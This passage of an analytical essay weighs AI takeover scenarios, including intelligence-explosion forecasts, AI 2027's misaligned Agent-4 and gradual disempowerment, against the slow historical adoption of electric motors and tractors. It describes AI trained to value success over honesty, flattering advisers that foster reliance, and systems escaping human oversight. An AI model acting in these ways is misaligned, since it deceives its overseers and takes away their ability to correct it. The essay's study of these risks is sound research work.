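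In Cotra's formula, scarce computing power weakens the effect of extra labour but doesn't cap it, so a hundred times the labour would still give ten times the progress. If experiments limit progress more strictly than the formula assumes, progress will level off at some multiple of today's speed, however many automated researchers a company runs. The early data look much the same in both cases, as they do for an adoption curve with an unknown ceiling.

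*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps, in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI now supplies much more labour than expected, but only slight evidence that labour can make up for scarce computing power. The findings count against the extreme view that extra researchers barely help unless computing power grows faster too, but don't test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that computing power will limit progress to several times today's pace. Some useful algorithms may also emerge only in larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

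Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is "far from inevitable", which seems fair. The premise about automated research can also hold if the pace of research is capped, because research at five times today's pace would make ten years' progress in two.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates considerably during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved the date when AI could replace an AI developer's programmers earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo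 and Halstead, 2026) made the dates only slightly earlier.

METR's assessment came next. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

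METR's assessment was the largest single reason for Lifland and colleagues' update, so the two should not count as independent evidence. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In their most aggressive model, so large an effect by November had less than a 4% chance. They infer that the model was wrong, but the measurement could also be inaccurate, and METR's range allows for that. Their other methods produce dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and several of them also use figures from Anthropic.

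The milestones in these updates all describe what AI can do, and only the scenario gives dates for a takeover.

| Milestone | What it means | Date | Capability or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A developer would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 in the first 2026 update | Capability |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A developer would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Capability |
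| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Capability |
| Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's work and security | One company relies on a misaligned system | September 2027 in the story | Partial control of one company |
| Takeover | People cannot take control back | 2030 in the story | Control of society |

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a forecast that does concern control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano is warning about what could happen soon, not giving a median date.

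### From one company to an economy

Faster research leads to a takeover only if the resulting system has aims that conflict with people's. In *AI 2027*, training rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks, and OpenBrain can check its honesty only in fields where researchers can tell a true answer from one that just looks true. Agent-4 therefore ends up caring about success more than honesty. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland puts the probability of the scenario's particular kind of aims at perhaps 10 or 20%, because anything so specific is unlikely to be right. The chance that an AI system has some harmful aim could be much higher. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

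The main evidence on the other side is that current AI systems mostly seem quite nice. According to Patel, an important crux in the debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil was how reassuring this is. It should be somewhat reassuring, since the same companies would train the next systems with similar methods. It is less so if AI systems do most of the designing and the people in charge can no longer follow the work, as happens at OpenBrain.

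Even if a misaligned system ran everything at one developer, it would control the company's computers and research but no critical functions outside the company. Other institutions would still have to give it authority, or it would have to seize their systems and keep them running.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk concerns this stage. Many people who are not very worried expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the real world. To make the disagreement concrete, Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their scientists' intellectual work. If the answer were two, an AI system in control of a laboratory would need human cooperation for a long time.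 If it were fifty, the system might soon be able to build substitutes for the workers it depended on.

A few institutions could still matter more than thousands of ordinary firms. An army that lets AI direct its operations gives it a kind of power that no number of office chatbots would have, and a survey of businesses would barely show the change. But institutions with that much responsibility are often slow to adopt anything, as air traffic control shows, and the scenario relies on rivalry and persuasion to speed them up. The premise about a few institutions is therefore the least well supported of the four. Having few decision-makers also makes a takeover easier to prevent, provided that they know what is happening. In *AI 2027*, a single committee decision determines whether people keep control or almost all of them die.

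## The view that ordinary adoption is itself how control is lost

On the third view, people may never face a single decision that could prevent the loss of control, like the one the committee faces in *AI 2027*. Firms, ministries and households rely on AI a little more each year, mostly for sensible reasons, until people have little influence over what happens and no practical way to get it back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, people lose control through ordinary adoption, which the first view treats as a reassuring obstacle because it is slow. No AI system has to seek power, and capabilities don't have to jump.

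### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons for this. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also can't run without human work, spending and consent, so even a selfish ruler has to keep enough people alive, trained and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way.

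The economy depends on people's work and pays them wages for it. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed at about 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work instead, the money would by default stop going mainly to workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones, but AI may compete for the harder ones too. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in the process and collapse before automation is complete, so a few years of rising wages would not refute their argument.

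States need taxes, soldiers and officials, and have had to offer their citizens something in return, such as schools and the vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income and so has less need to listen to its citizens. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, which machines that replaced them might not do. Rentier states are the closest thing the argument has to a test case, but they support only part of it. An oil-rich government may neglect most of its citizens, but it is still run by people, so it isn't an example of humans losing control altogether.

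The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to disappear along with them, but AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without human believers. An early example, which did little harm, is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then take on the character after a few lines of prompting.

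This view expects these possibilities to come about because of competition. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that keeps people in command may fall behind its rivals. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that mostly don't apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them will train for it, so employers will have fewer skilled people to hire even before AI has replaced anyone.

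Narayanan and Kapoor predict the reverse, that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good for business. Both predictions could be right at different times. Competition rewards firms for checking AI's work while it is unreliable, but the checking starts to look wasteful as errors get rarer.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In one, relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art now reaches a wider audience but who have little influence over the states around them. Economic growth could hide the change, because an economy can boom while less and less of it serves what people want.

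In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities or keep basic freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, and markets might stop supplying goods that take a lot of either to produce. Entertainment could still be abundant and cheap.

The second condition doesn't follow from the first. If people's share of income fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew twentyfold, their total income would still double. They could buy twice as much of anything whose price had not changed. The difficulty is land, because food needs it and its supply can't grow twentyfold. The case for absolute disempowerment therefore depends on a few scarce resources and on whether governments would reserve enough of them for people.

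### Why one institution may not rescue another

One remedy would be to use the state to protect people from the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies can also influence the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both government policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their work or taxes. If it also regulated AI-made culture to protect them from manipulation, it would gain power over what they believe.

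This shows that the remedies are risky, but they could still work. Institutions that mostly serve people today could also reinforce one another in people's favour, as when voters make a government restrain a harmful industry. In this argument, the loss of people's economic value starts the downward spiral. If that loss happened slowly or stopped partway, the outcome would depend on how well governments behaved in the meantime.

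### Dependence that costs too much to reverse

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a society might become unable to reverse its reliance on AI. AI systems first handle emails and paperwork, then manage whole supply chains. Business comes to move at a pace that only more AI can match, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. Armies cannot give up AI either, because a force without it would lose to one that had it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect control to be lost through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" rather than a coup.

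Their comparison with the power grid illustrates dependence but not loss of control. Modern societies can't do without electricity, but the grid doesn't make decisions for them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The danger is that these stop offering a realistic way to reverse the delegation.

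Imagine a company that makes water pumps and employs twelve people to buy parts. It brings AI into purchasing in four stages.

| Stage | Who settles an order | Cost of going back | Who has effective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A buyer, after reading the AI's recommendation | Almost nothing | The buyers |
| Prepared orders | A manager, who approves 400 a day | A few weeks of slower buying | The manager, until the checks become a formality |
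| Action | The AI, within a budget | Months of hiring and training | The AI over single orders, the directors over purchasing as a whole |
| No fallback | The AI, which also picks suppliers and negotiates contracts | A long halt in production, perhaps bankruptcy | The AI, if the directors can neither overrule nor replace it |

Even the advice stage is less safe than it looks. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who is always free to ignore an AI adviser but relies on it more with use. If ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, then from one round to the next:

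ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ how quickly reliance fades. With both held constant, ε settles at η/(η + δ). If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.02, the person ends up following the advice about 83% of the time, without deciding to. An adviser rewarded for approval may also gain by encouraging reliance, if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser never gains from this in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. The model leaves out people who learn from advice and then form their own plan, so it probably overstates the danger for a thoughtful buyer.

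At the second stage, a manager who approves 400 orders in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The AI gains effective control over individual orders when the manager stops really checking them, and no document would record the day that happened. It gains control over purchasing as a whole only at the fourth stage, and perhaps not even then. By that stage the directors can no longer do without AI, but they can still get rid of one that buys badly if they can switch to another developer's system. They lose that protection if every available system has the same fault, or if switching would stop the factory for longer than the company could survive.

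One pump maker does not perform a critical function, so society would lose control in this way only if something similar happened across many organisations, including those that could otherwise step in.

### Why slow adoption delays this path without blocking it

Slow adoption delays this kind of loss of control more directly than it delays a takeover that begins inside one AI developer, because people don't lose influence to systems that nobody uses. But slow adoption only means that AI takes longer to reach the same eventual level of use.

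Control would not be lost this way if reliance on AI stopped at a low level, as the use of hybrid corn did in the dry western states. That might happen if customers insisted on dealing with people, or if the law required a person to make certain decisions and that person really made them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such limits would survive competition, since the more money a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

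The process can also start well before AI works alone. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, workers will probably compete first against teams of people and AI assistants, and those teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

It would be hard to say when any of this became a takeover. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. A single large sale set off selling by high-speed trading programs, and American share prices fell, erasing almost $1 trillion, then rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The move to automated trading had taken years, so a historian could date the loss of control to the crash or to some unremarkable day long before it. The historian could also deny that people had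 lost control at all, since prices recovered and they went on running the market.

A gradual takeover would have the same problem on a larger scale. Power stations, banks and armies would pass the point of no return in different years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they had ceded authority.

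A gradual loss of control need not be slow. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 40% chance that people would cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that led to extinction. He expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. This forecast is alarming, but it still allows a decade for the loss of control and puts that loss before the deaths that would make it obvious.

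### Ownership, votes and helpful AI

People might keep control by owning capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the argument, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax AI systems' own earnings at more than 50%. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Property also depends on a state to enforce it, and that state might no longer need its citizens.

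The aristocrats lost power to other people, though, so their decline is better evidence that power can shift between groups of people than that humanity can lose it. And because most people own little capital, ownership would protect humanity as a whole better than it would protect most individuals.

Much the same is true of votes and law. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence, but expects it to pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. They deal with one another repeatedly, and it is hard to see why they would keep competing until they had all lost everything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that an extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as a future in which developers solve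 alignment but everyone loses power anyway.

A defender of the gradual view can answer that holding an office is different from holding power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has no say in setting them. That answer is only partly convincing, because English kings noticed that they were losing their powers. Parliament's side beheaded one in 1649, and another lost the throne in 1688.

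AI might also make people more powerful. A truthful AI adviser could warn shareholders that a new arrangement would take control away from them, or explain a bill to voters who had no time to read it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, requiring human oversight, and limiting what AI may own, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

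But honest advice helps only if people want it. The same notes describe a future with about twenty leading developers and hundreds of firms adapting their models, in which customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Such AI would be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to protect its users' real interests. According to the notes, this partial alignment probably would not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at the same time. That is reasonable, but it holds only if somebody chooses to use the improvements. Even good advice might not be enough if each firm knew that being the only one to hold back would ruin it.

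The notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it far better once it is under way. They probably will, but the pump company's directors would understand their dependence best at the fourth stage, when acting on that knowledge would cost the most.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat society as passive, and that Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the process. This is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and protest and explain why both might fail. But they say little about organised resistance, and they deal with revolution mainly by supposing that an AI-equipped state could predict and suppress it.

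Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and different relations between government and business, so a single, gradual loss of control worldwide is unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that gave up some of AI's benefits to protect human influence might fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the places where people had the least say. Differences between countries would therefore help only if the cautious ones stayed strong enough to defend their choice.

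Another of Jedlička's mechanisms seems to support the opposing view. Early technical choices can be very hard to undo, as when an Act of Parliament in 1846 settled which railway gauge Britain would use. Jedlička infers from this that many futures are possible, depending on who makes the early choices. It is also a reason to expect that a society that chose badly would be stuck with the result.

The best part of the critique is about conflict over new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause enough upheaval to redirect its development before it arrives.

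Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Timing probably matters a great deal. New York's elevator operators could bring the city to a halt in 1945 because it still needed them. Workers can use a strike against AI only while employers depend on their labour. Jedlička also allows that a society might follow the gradual scenario quietly for years before a revolt, and by then the state might be able to manage without the rebels.

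## Old capital and better machines to come: electric motors and tractors

People who expect AI to spread slowly often point to the electric motor, which took about 45 years to displace steam in American factories. The farm tractor also spread slowly, but for partly different reasons. Factory owners already had plants that worked, while many farmers were waiting for a tractor that suited their crops or had no reason to buy one while labour was cheap. Only some of these reasons apply to AI.

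### From one motor to many

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the system that electric motors replaced. A single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in a whole room.

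Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. They began by putting a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing belts and shafts. The power now came from a dam upriver, but the factory floor had not changed.

In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group an electric motor and a short shaft. A department with no work could then shut down while the others kept running. Factories could also have wings at right angles to the main building, which were hard to power from a central shaft. This arrangement typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even the largest saving would have cut total cost by less than 1%.

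The big gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could move through space that belts and shafts had filled. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These accounts came from early enthusiasts speaking to technical societies, so the typical factory may have gained less.

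Unit drive also often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Manufacturers had to change the machines too. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Devine concludes that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War.

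Steam engines supplied about 80% of the power for factory machinery around 1900. Electric motors supplied less than 5% in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and about 78% in 1929. If we assume a ceiling of 100%, the last three figures lie close to a logistic curve with a growth rate (b) of 0.12 per year, which takes about 37 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Productivity growth jumped in the 1920s, which that smooth curve doesn't show. According to David and Wright, American factories' output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Motors already supplied half the power when the surge began, but most of that capacity was still turning shafts. A forecaster who measured adoption by horsepower would have thought the change half finished before most of the benefit had appeared.

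### When to scrap a plant that works

Owners were slow to adopt unit drive even though it could raise output by a fifth. David and Wright attribute much of the delay before the 1920s to still-serviceable plants that it didn't pay to replace.

The money an owner has spent on an old plant is gone whether or not the plant stays open. The cost of keeping it for another year is therefore just its running cost, such as wages, fuel and repairs. A new plant has a running cost too, but the owner also has to pay for the plant itself. Spread over the plant's life, that payment becomes a yearly capital charge, which covers interest and wear. Leaving aside any scrap value, the owner should replace the old plant only if:

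old running cost > new running cost + capital charge

Suppose the old plant costs 10 a year to run, and a new one would cost 7 plus a capital charge of 4. Replacing the old plant would raise the yearly cost from 10 to 11, so the owner keeps it. Somebody building a factory from nothing would still choose the new design, because the old design would also carry a capital charge. If that charge were also 4, the old design would cost 14 a year and the new one 11. If the charge on the new plant fell to 2.5, replacement would cost 9.5 a year, and the owner should scrap the old plant at once.

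A new technology therefore spreads much faster in a growing industry. Suppose factories last forty years and nobody scraps one early, so a fortieth of the original stock closes each year. After ten years, new plants make up 25% of an industry that stayed the same size. In an industry that grew 5% a year, they make up 54%, because all the extra capacity is new. Devine reports that electricity companies likewise found it harder to sell power to firms that already generated their own than to firms putting up new buildings.

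In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) used records of individual North Carolina factories to look for the causes of delay. The share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, and factories that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that didn't. Steam-powered factories were more likely to switch than water-powered ones, which Damron takes as a sign that owners had sunk a lot of money in water power. The replacement rule suggests that coal also mattered. Owners of steam engines had sunk money too, but they had to buy coal every year, so they had more to save by switching.

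Other owners may have wanted to switch but been unable to. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, perhaps because they could raise money more easily. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to electrify, but this advantage disappeared beyond about 30 km because the grid was still limited. The replacement rule assumes that an owner can borrow the money and buy the power, so it explains only part of the delay.

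### When to wait for a better machine

An owner with nothing to scrap may still do well to wait. Suppose a machine costs P today and its price is falling by a fraction g each year. Somebody who puts off buying it for a year can leave the money in the bank and earn rP, where r is the interest rate. The machine then costs (1 − g)P, which saves another gP. If machines don't wear out, the early buyer and the late buyer are in the same position after that year, except that the early buyer has had a year's use of the machine. Call the value of that use B. It is better to buy now only if:

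B > (r + g)P

If a machine costs 100 and the interest rate is 5%, its yearly benefit must exceed 5 to justify buying it now when prices are steady, and 25 when they are falling by 20% a year. A machine that brings in 10 a year is worth buying if its price is steady, since it earns twice the interest on 100. If its price is falling by 20% a year, the buyer should wait a little over four years, until it costs 40.

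If buyers expect a machine to improve and can't add the improvement to one they already own, they have a reason to wait, just as they would if they expected the price to fall. When a technology is improving quickly, buyers have strong reasons both to buy now, because of the improvements already made, and to wait for the ones still to come.

### Tractors, horses and wages

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Farmers bought tractors much faster after 1940, even though the inflation-adjusted price was about the same in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s. Since price didn't explain the slow change, many economists blamed obstacles such as a shortage of credit or farms that were too small. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, asked how fast tractors would have spread without these obstacles.

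In their model, farmers rent tractors, horses and land by the year and always choose the cheapest combination. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model produces an S-curve of tractor adoption close to the real one between 1910 and 1960.

Tractors spread slowly at first partly because early models were poor. By Manuelli and Seshadri's index, the average quality of new tractors more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Labour was also cheap, which favoured horses because working with them took a lot of it. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. With wages held at their 1910 level, their model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With quality held at its 1910 level, it also predicts far too few, especially after 1940.

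The model fits the data well partly because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity so that total output matched in the years between. The path of tractor numbers between those dates is a fairer test, and the model does well on it. This shows that obstacles aren't needed to explain the national total, but not that farmers faced none.

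The replacement rule for old industrial plants also fits farm horses well. When wages fell in the early 1930s, horses became cheaper to work with, so farmers had less reason to give them up. When wages doubled in the 1940s, the running cost of horses rose much more than that of tractors.

The rule for waiting helps explain slow adoption mainly in the early years. The quality-adjusted price of a tractor fell steeply until the mid-1920s, so a farmer who waited could expect a much better bargain. After that, farmers had little to gain by waiting. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that the quality a farmer got for each dollar rose by about 50% between 1920 and 1955, or only 1.2% a year. For a machine costing 100, that rate raises the yearly benefit needed to justify buying now from 5 to just over 6.

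### A tractor that could not work in corn

In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017), the main objection to Manuelli and Seshadri's account is that an average index of quality doesn't show that the same tractor could be worth a great deal to one farmer and almost nothing to another. The Fordson, which Ford introduced in 1917, was small and cheap and worked well with existing ploughs and grain harvesters, but it sat too low to tend row crops such as corn and cotton without damaging the plants. A 1922 study found that tractors of this kind could do 77% of the field operations in growing common grains but only 38% of those in growing row crops.

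To a corn farmer, a tractor that did 38% of the work was worth far less than half as much as one that did 77%. According to the 1922 study, the jobs a tractor couldn't do on a corn farm needed four to six horses, and five or six horses could work the entire farm, so a farmer who bought a tractor would have had to keep nearly all the horses too. Tending the growing corn was a bottleneck task, one that nobody could yet mechanise and that limited the gain from mechanising the others.

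International Harvester was working on a tractor for all kinds of field work by 1919, while Ford had no such project. In 1921 Harvester's executives voted to stop funding the work, which survived only because the company's president had set money aside for it. Harvester's Farmall, which had high clearance and adjustable wheels, went on sale in 1925, and other manufacturers soon copied it.

Gross compared about a thousand counties in the American Midwest before and after the change. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor ownership rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of farmland planted with wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. If early tractors had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country, ownership across the Midwest would have been about 25% higher in 1930. Ownership in 1940 would have been about the same as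 it was, because corn farmers had caught up by then.

A shortage of credit is a less convincing explanation. Farmers in North and South Dakota were among the first to buy tractors, even though wheat prices had collapsed and lenders were foreclosing on nearly half the mortgages there. Around 1930, about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car but only 25% had a tractor, so many farmers could evidently pay for a machine they wanted.

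In the cotton states, tractor adoption depended heavily on how farms hired workers. No affordable machine could pick cotton well, so farms needed many workers at harvest. Across much of the South, landowners secured them with year-long sharecropping contracts. Since these workers were already there in spring, a tractor for ploughing saved little, and fewer than 5% of farms in the sharecropping states had one in 1940. Farmers in Texas and Oklahoma could hire migrant workers for the harvest alone. They mechanised the rest of the year's work in the 1930s, and tractors became about as common there as in much of the country outside the South.

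Rinehart (2026), in *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, uses Gross's findings to argue that AI is in its "Wheat Belt stage": it already helps with narrow categories of work, but its spread to other work will depend less on what models can do than on whether firms can reorganise around them. The comparison fits the uneven spread of AI. But corn farmers adopted late because they were waiting for a suitable tractor, not because they were slow to reorganise, and they caught up within fifteen years of getting one. If AI is at the same stage, when it reaches the next stage depends heavily on AI developers.

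### What changes when the machine is rented

Most organisations pay a developer or a cloud company for access to AI instead of buying the computers that run it. A similar arrangement helped electricity to spread. Many small manufacturers could not afford a power plant, and had often rented shaft power along with their floor space. Once electricity companies could supply them, they could run motors without generating their own electricity. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and install them without charge. By Devine's figures, the share of factories' motor capacity that ran on bought power rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919.

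Renting turns most of the capital charge in the replacement rule into a running cost, which the user can stop paying at any time. A firm still has to pay for integration, and it can't recover that money if the project fails. The old way of working may also be easier to displace than a steam-powered factory was, because where AI competes with people's time, the old cost is mostly wages, which an employer can stop paying.

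Suppose an office job costs a firm 10 a year in wages, and an AI service that could do it costs 5 a year plus 12 for setup, spread over four years. Ignoring interest, the firm would pay 8 a year for the AI and should switch. If setup cost 24, the firm would pay 11 a year and should keep the employee. The setup cost determines the choice here, and a lower price for the AI service could save the firm at most 5 a year.

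Old equipment still matters where AI would have to replace it or work through it. A power company has the same reason to keep a sound control system as the factory owner had to keep a steam engine. Critical functions depend on a good deal of such equipment, so AI could take over much of a power company's office work long before it ran the plant.

The rule for waiting largely holds even when machines can be rented. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, the rent on a tractor covers interest, wear and the machine's expected fall in value. Without wear, a machine worth 100 today and 80 next year would rent for 25 at an interest rate of 5%, if the user pays at the end of the year. A buyer would stop waiting when the year's benefit from the machine reached the same amount. Computer chips also lose value when better ones are on the way, and a company that rents them out has to recover the loss from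 its customers.

The renter does avoid being stuck with an old machine. Gross found that in 1940, farms with tractors were much more likely to be using one made before 1930 if they were in wheat-growing counties than if they were in corn-growing counties. Farms in the wheat counties had bought early and seldom upgraded. A firm that rents AI can switch to a better model without having to sell the old one.

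A firm may want to postpone integrating an AI system if it expects the work to get cheaper. If connecting the system to the firm's records costs 100 this year, and next year's system is expected to need half as much work, then waiting a year saves 50 on the work. At an interest rate of 5%, it also saves 5 in interest, so the firm should start now only if a year's use is worth more than 55. If costs did keep halving each year, a firm that stood to gain 20 a year should start after about a year and a half. Rapid improvement can therefore delay adoption without delaying it for decades.

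The corn farmer's problem is the most likely to recur with AI. AI that does 80% of a job may save an employer little if someone still has to be there all day for the other 20%. It saves far more if one person can do the remaining work for several jobs, much as Texan farmers could hire pickers just for the harvest.

The bottleneck could also disappear more suddenly than it did on farms. Harvester had to build and sell every Farmall, whereas an AI developer that solved the last part of a job could supply the new version to all its existing customers within days. Customers that had already integrated the AI might then go from using it for part of the job to relying on it for the whole job, after years of little change.

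### Wages and investment in the 1920s

Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914, which removed one obstacle to electrification. But David and Wright think the technology alone can't explain the surge of the 1920s. American labour had also become expensive. More than a million Europeans a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new immigration laws ended the flow. After 1920, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Firms were also investing heavily in new plants, which they could design for unit drive from the start.

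Under the replacement rule, a rise in wages can justify scrapping an old plant. In the earlier example, the old plant cost 10 a year to run and the new one 7. Suppose wages made up 8 of the 10 and 5 of the 7. If wages rise by half, the old plant costs 14 a year to run and the new one 9.5, or 13.5 with its capital charge of 4. An owner who was right to keep the old plant should now scrap it, even though motors are no better than before. Higher wages affected all kinds of factories at once, which fits David and Wright's finding that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 main groups of industries.

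Economists dispute how much of that growth came from electricity. David and Wright relied on estimates that the economist John Kendrick published in 1961. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, accounted more fully for workers' rising education. They found that productivity in the private economy grew by 1.3% a year between 1899 and 1941, compared with Kendrick's 1.7%, and they reject the idea that indirect benefits of electricity drove this growth. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity bonus from electric power. These results weaken the case that motors caused the boom, but they don't cast much doubt on the explanation for why owners had kept their old plants.

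Wages could speed up or slow down the adoption of AI. A shortage of workers would make employers adopt it faster. But if AI put many people out of work, wages might fall, and employers would have less reason to replace the workers they still had. Low wages similarly helped keep horses on American farms in the early 1930s. Falling wages would have little effect on adoption if AI cost only a small fraction of even the reduced wage.

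Later adopters may need less time than the first ones. Britain set up its Central Electricity Board in 1926 and built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that British firms could adopt a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes.

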